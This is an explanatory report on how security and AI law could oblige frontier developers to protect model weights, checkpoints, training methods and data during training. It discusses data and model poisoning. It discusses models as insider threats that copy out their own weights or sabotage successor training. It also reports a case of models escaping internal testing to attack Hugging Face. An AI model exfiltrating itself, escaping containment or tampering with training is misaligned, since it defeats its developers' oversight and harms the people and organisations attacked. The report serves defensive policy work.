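# Security duties for frontier AI training: how cybersecurity and biosecurity law could be extended to model developers

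## What needs protecting while a frontier model is being trained?

Security duties for frontier AI training are legal obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models to protect those models, and the work that produces them, before the public can use them. There are few of these companies, known as frontier developers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. California's law on the subject applies only when training uses more than 10^26 computing operations. A few such duties already exist, but most security law covers other things, such as computer networks, power grids, exports of sensitive technology and dangerous pathogens. Whether that older law can be usefully applied to AI training depends on what a training run produces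 and what could go wrong with it.

### What a training run produces

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined in layers. During training, software repeatedly measures the network's mistakes and reduces them by adjusting the strength of the connections between units. The numbers that record these strengths are called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

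Developers train a frontier model in stages that overlap in practice. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on selected examples, rewards some outputs and penalises others, and runs tests between rounds until the results are good enough. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. Employees then typically use the model in their own work for a while. The *development stage* covers all of this, from data collection until the company offers the model to outside users.

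A run of that size can fail halfway through, so developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Every checkpoint is another file worth stealing, which makes them hard to secure. Losing a checkpoint can be worse than losing the finished model, because a checkpoint from the end of pre-training has much of the model's knowledge but little or none of its training to refuse harmful requests. Developers also leave safeguards out of some versions on purpose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept "helpful only" snapshots alongside the standard version while it trained Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities.

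The *training cluster* consists of the chips, network links and storage used for a training run. It may fill one data centre or several, and some developers rent their computing power from specialised providers. Legal duties on the data centre's operator and the model's owner can therefore fall on different companies.

Developers' know-how also needs protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build and run. Some of this knowledge is in tens of thousands of lines of training code, some is in internal documents, and some is only in researchers' heads. Research cited in the study estimates that such ideas increase effective computing power roughly threefold every year. Insights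 can be harder to guard than weights, which are a large digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. An important insight may be short enough to slip out in conversation at a party, as participants in the RAND workshop attested. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

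Data is the hardest asset to generalise about. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Other data is sensitive, such as personal information about users or specialised biological data. Developers also hold the questions and answers they use to test whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some of this material is hazardous to publish, and training a model on leaked answers makes the test worthless.

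### Why a duty that begins at release begins late

Much of what makes a commercial model reasonably safe is outside its weights. The company runs the model on machines it controls, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for misuse and closes accounts. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards.

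A stolen model keeps its refusals, because post-training wrote them into the weights. But more training can remove them, and Delaney and colleagues list this among the consequences of *exfiltration*, the copying of weights or other secrets out of the developer's systems without permission. An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), lists only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model: computing power to run it, and knowledge of its architecture, which an attacker might infer from the weights. Rules about how a developer offers its product to customers don't cover the theft or what the thief does with the model.

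Duties that begin at release may also leave a developer unregulated for months while it uses the model internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. The interval has since shortened (outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though internal testing may have started earlier), but it has not disappeared. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to make it generally available, so a duty tied to general release would not have applied to it.

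An unreleased model can also cause harm without being stolen or used by a customer. Employees often use it with fewer safeguards than customers would have, and the company gives it access to code, research systems and sometimes security controls. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers' growing reliance on such models for AI research, with little visibility for policymakers or the public. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped internal testing and carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

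The danger continues after release. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one on public offer, and possibly harder. This supports starting security duties earlier and continuing them after release. Some existing texts may already apply before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the word "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. A company facing a penalty would contest this interpretation.

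### Theft, tampering and dangerous capability

Theft is the harm most people have in mind, but few cases are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of a single irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count. At the end of September 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, noted that few cases of stolen weights were known even then. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained far more often of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and it mostly concerns models already available to users. The worry about weights therefore rests less on past thefts than on what a single theft would do and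 who might attempt it. RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, sorts attackers from amateurs to the most capable states.

Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, because a company that loses them loses its lead over competitors. In its 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis argued that this incentive makes a law unnecessary and doubted that mandatory rules would change much. But the company does not bear the harm that a hostile government or criminal group then does with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. A company can therefore spend enough on security to protect its own interests but too little to protect everyone else, particularly against attackers who are very expensive to stop.

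An attacker who tampers with training changes the resulting model instead of stealing it. The attacker might slip corrupted examples into the training data (data poisoning) or corrupt a ready-made component that the developer builds on (model poisoning). Delaney and colleagues add further targets: the training code, the tasks on which a model is rewarded, the tests, and the other AI models that grade its answers. Timing matters more for tampering than for theft, because a change made during training ends up spread across the weights, where no one can find it simply by inspecting them. If the corrupted model then helps to write data or code for its successor, the damage can compound. Tampering has nonetheless received less attention than theft. The 2024 RAND study covered only theft, copying and mimicry of weights and excluded the protection of a model's integrity, so a high score on its scale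 does not guarantee that nobody has interfered with the training.

Both are still familiar security problems, in which someone does something the system's owner has not authorised and wants to prevent. Banks, telephone companies and weapons laboratories have long dealt with outsiders who break in and insiders who abuse their position. Their usual remedies of limiting access, vetting staff, watching the network and keeping logs also apply here. The one new feature is that the insider may be the model. Delaney and colleagues treat a model that copies out its own weights, or sabotages the training of the next one, as a threat to plan for alongside disloyal employees. This makes monitoring harder, but the problem is still unauthorised action inside a guarded system.

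A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous even if its developer's staff are honest and nobody steals the model or tampers with its training data. A developer can lawfully gather scientific text, train on it, and finish with a model with extensive knowledge of virology. How much practical help such models give is still disputed, but any danger lies in the model itself. Perfect security would usefully limit who has the model, but the company's own employees could still use it. Some of them have to, if only to find out what it can do. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which people worked on virology protocols with a version of Mythos Preview that had no safeguards, and compared them with others who had an older model or none.

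Security law has no obvious terms for this problem, because it protects an asset on its owner's behalf, and here the owner's project is the source of the risk. A duty that addressed it would have to govern decisions about the product itself: which data to leave out, what to test for and how often, when to stop a run, and which employees may use a version without safeguards. Unlike stronger protection against theft, such a rule can remove useful knowledge along with the hazard, because the knowledge that might help an attacker overlaps with the knowledge that might speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

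Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A law can hardly forbid a company to create a capability that the company cannot yet measure. Governments have therefore used the amount of computing power in a training run as a proxy for danger, since a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve individual runs in advance, as they do for certain high-risk biological experiments. The comparison fits in that researchers may also create the hazard in those experiments. It is weaker in that a reviewer of a laboratory experiment usually knows which organism is involved, whereas a regulator cannot tell from a count of computing operations what a model can do in biology.

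### The law that might apply

Four areas of law are relevant to these harms. AI statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act regulate model developers directly, requiring them to plan for severe risks and report on them. Cybersecurity and infrastructure law requires operators of important networks and facilities to manage security risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Export control law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Law on biological weapons and pathogens bans the weapons and limits who may possess or transfer dangerous organisms and toxins.

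Whether any of these laws protects a training run depends on whom it covers, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is.

An older law is most likely to fail on coverage, because legislators chose its categories (operator, exporter, laboratory) without model developers in mind. Coverage can also start too late, since a statute that applies to a company only once it has a product on the market misses the development stage, however strict its terms.

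A few words in a law can determine how demanding its security duty is. The EU's data protection regulation asks for "appropriate" security measures and leaves each organisation to argue about what that means. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe its risk practices and follow its own plan. Neither sets a minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so a company could comply fully and still be poorly defended.

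Unless someone checks that developers meet their security duties, compliance depends on the developers' goodwill. Checking is difficult when outsiders know so little about what happens inside these companies. Convergence Analysis doubted that government agencies could thoroughly evaluate a frontier developer's security and cited the sporadic enforcement of data protection law as a warning, though it acknowledged that having only a few companies to watch would help.

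Sanctions range from fines to prison terms and the loss of a licence, and they usually come after the failure. This is a serious weakness when model weights are stolen, because no penalty can retrieve the copy. A sanction protects the model only to the extent that the threat of it changes what the company spends and does before a theft.

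## How strong must the security be, and against whom?

A law can name the attacker that a developer's security has to stop, instead of asking for "appropriate" security. The vocabulary for this approach comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and defines a security level for each class.

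### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or the access an employee already has |
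| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 requires little more than a competently run technology company already has: multi-factor login, restricted access to sensitive files and off-the-shelf security products. At SL2, the company applies basic measures like these throughout, keeps weights only on servers, tracks the copies and has outsiders review its defences. SL2 doesn't protect against employees who turn on the company, although Nevo and colleagues count them among the biggest risks at that level.

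SL3 covers insiders. The company reduces the number of people with access to the weights, and those who keep access must use a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. It also runs an insider threat programme and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Because the attacker may already be inside the company or know the system better than the people who built it, SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence.

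At SL4 the company relies on hardware rather than ordinary software at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data leaves the system that stores the weights. *Confidential computing*, which uses protected areas inside the chips, shields the weights while the model runs. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and accepts a considerable loss of convenience and efficiency. The number of independent layers rises to four.

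Under SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when they are serving customers. Nobody enters without supervision, and hardware and software come only from the company or extremely reliable suppliers.

RAND thought that developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These included gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and hiring outside experts to simulate realistic attacks. Confidential computing was harder, and in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use. SL5 wasn't yet possible, because nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. The missing measures might take five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies. The definitions reflect this uncertainty. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker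 its level is meant for, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim meets that standard.

### How RAND built the scale, and where experts disagreed

The researchers catalogued 38 attack routes in nine groups, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to suppliers, break-ins and bribery. They generally included a route only if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if several experts vouched for it. With experts' help, they then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company with SL1 defences. The lowest score meant a chance of up to 20 per cent, and the highest meant more than 80 per cent. At least eight routes were probably feasible only for states. The researchers generally assigned each control to the lowest security level at which the attacker could use the route it blocks.

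The scores are structured expert judgements. The team interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry, and describes the scores as a rough centre of their opinions. The public evidence the team used also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered or disclosed, so the scores may understate what states can do.

Each score also describes a single attempt, so a system that will "likely" stop one SL4-class operation may still fail against a series of them. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. The top states can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, though not all against the same company.

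The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said a model couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access to its weights fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A legislator could therefore cite something close to a professional consensus for requiring SL3, but requiring SL4 would mean taking a side in the dispute and imposing the measures whose harm to productivity the experts disputed most.

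### How long it takes to copy a model

One SL4 control, the limit on outgoing traffic, is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose that a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, as the individual numbers in its weights are called. At one byte each, they fill 1.05 terabytes. The time needed to send them out is:

copying time in seconds = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ bits per second

Copying the model's weights would take 14 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or almost ten days at 10 megabits a second. Both times double if each parameter takes two bytes instead of one.

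A connection this slow can still carry plenty of text. At about six bytes per English word, 10 megabits a second is roughly 200,000 words every second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the same difference in size for another purpose. It suggests that inspectors could restrict the traffic in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer questions but can't efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites.

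Ten days helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data centres, wants a limit that works even if the theft goes unnoticed. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires hardware that caps outgoing traffic at a rate low enough that copying the weights would take an acceptably long time. For copying the 1.05-terabyte model to take a year, the cap would have to be about 0.27 megabits a second. That would still carry more than 5,000 words a second, which is a lot for a research team but may be very little for a public product with millions of users.

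RAND's experts disagreed sharply about capping outbound data. Some considered a cap extremely useful and expected it to disrupt little work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The answer probably depends partly on the stage of development. According to the draft, a cap works only when the weights are much larger than everything the company legitimately needs to send out. That condition is easier to meet during training and internal use than after a public launch, so the cap suits the development stage particularly well.

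A cap on outbound traffic doesn't protect small secrets. Fifty thousand lines of training code, at 40 characters a line, come to two megabytes, which would take under two seconds to send at 10 megabits a second. A cap also can't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, protect a forgotten checkpoint on another system, or keep corrupted data out. A law that required only a traffic limit would leave most of RAND's 38 attack routes open.

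### The draft standard for SL5

The traffic cap is one part of a much larger design. Version 0.1 of the draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, covers only the requirements that a company must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

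Under the draft, a developer would both train its most sensitive models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in even more isolated parts of that network, called *weight enclaves*. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers couldn't experiment with the weights interactively. The buildings would meet an adapted version of the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with shielding against stray electronic signals, double-door entrances, and at least two authorised people present at all times.

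These rules would take away much of researchers' freedom, and the restriction on location may be the most burdensome. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. In ordinary distributed training, sites repeatedly exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. Sending one such update for the 1.05-terabyte model through a 10-megabit-per-second limit would take almost ten days. The proposal acknowledges that this rule might make training across several sites impossible. It mentions daily deliveries of physical media as a speculative workaround for one kind of training, and calls for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead.

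Some of the delay is outside the developer's control. Chip makers need years to add security features, so a customer who asks late can't influence a finished design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial products generally don't claim to withstand physical attack. The authors are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A developer may need government help, possibly through new legislation.

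These estimates are more useful to a legislator at this stage than a price would be. If lawmakers wait until a model clearly needs SL5, the buildings and chips will be ready years too late, but requiring SL5 now would force developers to comply with a draft in which several central requirements are still listed as open questions.

### Standards a law could cite

Nevo and colleagues say their levels aren't meant to serve as a standard. The levels describe outcomes and sample measures that might achieve them, and a company could reach the same outcome in a different way. This makes "SL4" awkward to write into a statute. But Nevo and colleagues also attached existing US standards to several levels, and legislators and contract lawyers already cite standards of this kind.

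| Level | Standard attached to it | What the standard is for |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | NIST Secure Software Development Framework | Writing software with fewer security flaws |
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data |
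| SL5 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | The most closely guarded classified information |

NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CMMC is the Defense Department's certification scheme for its contractors. Each standard in the table is one item on a long list of measures, so a developer that met FedRAMP High would satisfy one SL4 requirement but might still have no hardware limit on outgoing traffic.

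A more flexible option is SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. Many of its entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The entry on exfiltration, for example, requires an organisation to prevent it and to run tests, but the organisation decides how often to test. If a law only cited the catalogue, developers would choose much of their own obligation. An *overlay* fills in the blanks and adds guidance for a particular kind of system. The SL5 draft is an overlay, but it leaves the exact traffic limit to each developer. A regulator could instead set a minimum time for copying the model, which together with the model's size would determine the limit.

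An overlay also needs a starting point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the catalogue's set of controls for high-impact systems until there is a standard specifically for AI data centres. It adds that, outside classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely deal adequately with stray electronic signals. NIST (2026) starts lower, assuming a moderate-impact system in its outline of an overlay for predictive AI. NIST plans separate sets of controls for other types of AI, so this outline doesn't settle what a frontier developer needs, but a legislator shouldn't assume that an AI security overlay was written to protect against foreign intelligence services.

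The closest NIST has come to a standard for training sites is a draft from July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and identifies the threats that the existing guidance misses. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chain to a related project. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September 2026 and is meant to support later guidelines, which private companies could follow voluntarily. Legislators who want a statute to rely on a finished NIST standard for the whole training site would have to wait for one or order NIST to write it.

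Tampering needs separate treatment because RAND's scale leaves it out. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body for AI testing and standards, write voluntary standards for frontier developers. The upper tiers of these standards would protect against tampering by the same attackers as SL4 and SL5. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk is a weaker candidate for a legal security duty, since it mainly organises how a company identifies and handles risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of large models and adds resources on protecting weights.

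### What developers have promised and how far they have got

Frontier developers made security promises before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies have since revised them. Such policies commit a developer to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and they often describe the required security in terms of the attackers it should stop.

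A developer's promise to protect against a particular attacker is hard to check unless it also names the security measures. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues found that developers' voluntary policies had not yet set out concrete plans for such measures, and offered their own security levels as a rough blueprint. Without a common benchmark, two companies can promise protection against the same attacker and do very different things. Vague promises matter more now that laws such as SB 53 hold developers to their own published plans, because the resulting legal duties are vague too.

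There is little public evidence of how secure frontier developers actually are. RAND reported in 2024 that they had not fully implemented its urgent recommendations. *Security*, an undated talk by the SL5 draft's first author, estimates that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. If she is right, most developers were still working on protection against criminals and disloyal employees, two levels below the protection needed against the most serious state operations.

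More recent work gives little reason to think the problem is solved. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth, two years after RAND had recommended work on both. Common methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh, which suggests that even a willing developer would struggle to prove its security level to outsiders. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits and testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. Two of them also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two documents' agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

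Security staff at the largest developers take part in this work. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, and notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Helping to design SL5 doesn't commit their companies to building it, and the task force itself aims only to keep that option open.

### When the insider is the model

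RAND's scale is based on human attackers, so a model working inside its developer's network fits it badly. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a distinct form of insider threat, whether training gave it unintended aims or an attacker has manipulated it.

Many defences against states also help against misaligned models. A hardware cap on outgoing traffic works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the data. The draft also keeps most AI-run experiments away from the weights, in confined environments with limited privileges, so that code people haven't fully reviewed never runs inside an enclave. Its first version has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though later versions are expected to add some.

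Defences designed for employees are less useful against a model. A company can check a job applicant's references, and an employee who steals weights risks prison, but neither safeguard has an obvious equivalent for a model. The RAND scale also assumes that an insider has valuable access but far less skill and fewer resources than an outside criminal group. A model with advanced hacking abilities could have both the access and the skill, and many copies of it could work at once. No class on the scale describes that attacker, so a developer could meet SL3's insider requirements and still be unprepared for its own model.

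The developer also cannot isolate the model completely, because it wants the model to do useful work. It has to decide which files, tools and systems each AI agent may use, and check that the agent keeps to those limits. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for such permissions third in importance, and the study of how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on fifth in cost-effectiveness. Both still need to be developed, so a law that required developers to secure their networks against their own models would have few established measures to cite.

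## What do the AI laws in force require developers to secure?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them to an "adequate" level. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to write a document describing their own security practices, and then to follow it. The EU and California duties already apply. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's a year later.

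### Adequate security under the EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four main duties: evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out that the duty to protect covers both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that trains on rented chips is therefore responsible for security at a data centre it doesn't run, and has to obtain that security through its contract with the operator.

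The Act doesn't define "adequate". Recital 115, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. That list covers most of what a training run produces. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and can't create a duty.

It is also unclear how early the duty begins. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market. One way to reconcile these texts is that a company selling a model in the EU must be able to show it handled the risks properly during development. The Commission could then examine a past training run, but it might have no power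 over a company that never offers the model in the EU.

It is even less clear whether the duty covers models that a company only uses internally. Recital 97 generally exempts them, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Both are reasons to think the duty covers the development stage, though a developer facing a fine would certainly cite Article 2 against that reading.

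### The measures in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance. Developers may also use other means. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, still has to comply with Article 55, but without an agreed list of measures to point to.

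A developer that signs the Code must set a *security goal* that states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' current and future capabilities. An earlier draft referred to RAND's SL3, but the final Code doesn't specify a RAND level. The attackers it lists are roughly those of SL3, namely criminals, industrial spies and disloyal employees. A developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services must plan for them too, but it decides for itself whether to expect them, and the Code doesn't specify how large an operation the defences should withstand.

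The Code then lists security measures, which fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeping intruders off the company's network | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Protecting unreleased weights | A register of every copy, encryption, restricted access to data centres, confidential computing where appropriate |
| Securing the software that can reach the weights | Access only for people and programs that need it, with a review at least every six months; limits on output rates |
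| Guarding against insiders | Background checks, isolated environments that hinder a model from copying itself out, checks for tampered training data |
| Finding weaknesses and intrusions | Independent security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, continuous monitoring |

These measures fall at different RAND levels. A register of copies is an SL2 measure, for example, while confidential computing belongs to SL4. The list also goes beyond RAND's scale, because it covers tampering with training data and treats the model as a possible insider. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, emphasises the Code's requirements on physical security and insider risk, which a company might neglect if it leaves cybersecurity to its IT department. Training methods get some protection from the general network measures, but less than weights, which have the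 most specific controls.

A developer can depart from a listed measure if it achieves the same objective in another way, which is sensible because companies organise their systems differently and better techniques may appear. It can also delay measures so that protection increases with the model's capabilities. Delay is better suited to the risk of theft than to the risk of tampering. A half-trained model may not be worth much to a thief, but someone who corrupts the training code early can affect everything that follows. The SL5 draft also shows that some protections take years to prepare, so a developer that waits for the capability to appear may be unable to add them in time.

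The broadest exception removes the security commitment for any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but an attacker might still want to corrupt it, particularly if many people use it. The exception also doesn't explain how to compare a model that is worse than a public one at most tasks but better at biology. For other models, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

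A general principle in the Code makes these requirements stricter than the exceptions suggest. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Developers must therefore keep up as security improves. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interprets the Code as requiring a signatory's safety and security framework to describe how it will meet the security commitment. On that reading, a signatory must produce a document much like the one the US states require. It must also achieve objectives that it didn't choose.

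CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement at the time of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and described it as a minimum standard. The security part of that standard consists mainly of objectives, so two signatories could expect different attackers, build different defences and both claim to comply. How much protection the Code provides will therefore depend on how closely the Commission examines those claims.

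### What the Commission can do about it

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and have them recalled. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for inadequate security, so a developer that answers a request about its security with marketing material risks a fine.

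The Commission's other powers fit products better than training sites. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model through software interfaces or source code, but doesn't mention visits to a data centre. Such access can show what a model is capable of, but not whether a former employee can still enter the server room. A recall can take a dangerous product off the market, but it does nothing against theft, and there is no product to recall while a model is in training. For security during development, the Commission therefore depends heavily on the documents it receives and on its ability to recognise a poor answer.

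### Three states, one template

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act share most of their definitions and much of their wording. All three apply their security provisions only to a *large frontier developer*. This is a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total.

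| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish about securing unreleased weights | How it "approaches" the matter | "In detail", how it "handles" the matter | How it "approaches" the matter |
| Minimum level of security | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Start of the duty to publish and follow a security policy | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
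| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Section 10(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, including its part on unreleased weights, from 1 January 2028. Some accounts say this security duty starts in 2027, probably because other parts of the act apply earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, and Section 18 requires a separate disclosure statement from that day. The later date matters less because any company large enough for the Illinois duty has probably been subject to California's since January 2026.

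New York also requires a disclosure statement, which is close to a licence because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. But the developer only has to give its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, which could reveal a worrying foreign investor. Neither statute makes permission to train depend on who the investors are or how well the company protects its weights. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

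### What the state laws say about weights

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company, so the clause covers tampering as well as theft. New York and Illinois use the same words.

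The clause's most important omission is the rest of the training run, including training code, research ideas, data and test questions. A developer could comply without writing anything about how it protects the methods behind its next model, even though a competitor might value those methods more than the current model's weights.

"Unreleased" could mean weights that the company hasn't published, or weights of a model that it hasn't yet offered to customers. The first reading is more useful, since the weights of a commercial model stay secret after launch and are just as worth stealing. The laws also seem to cover checkpoints, because their definitions of a frontier developer include a company that has only started training. But all three define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a half-finished model doesn't yet qualify.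 A legislature that wanted to cover the whole development stage could mention checkpoints explicitly.

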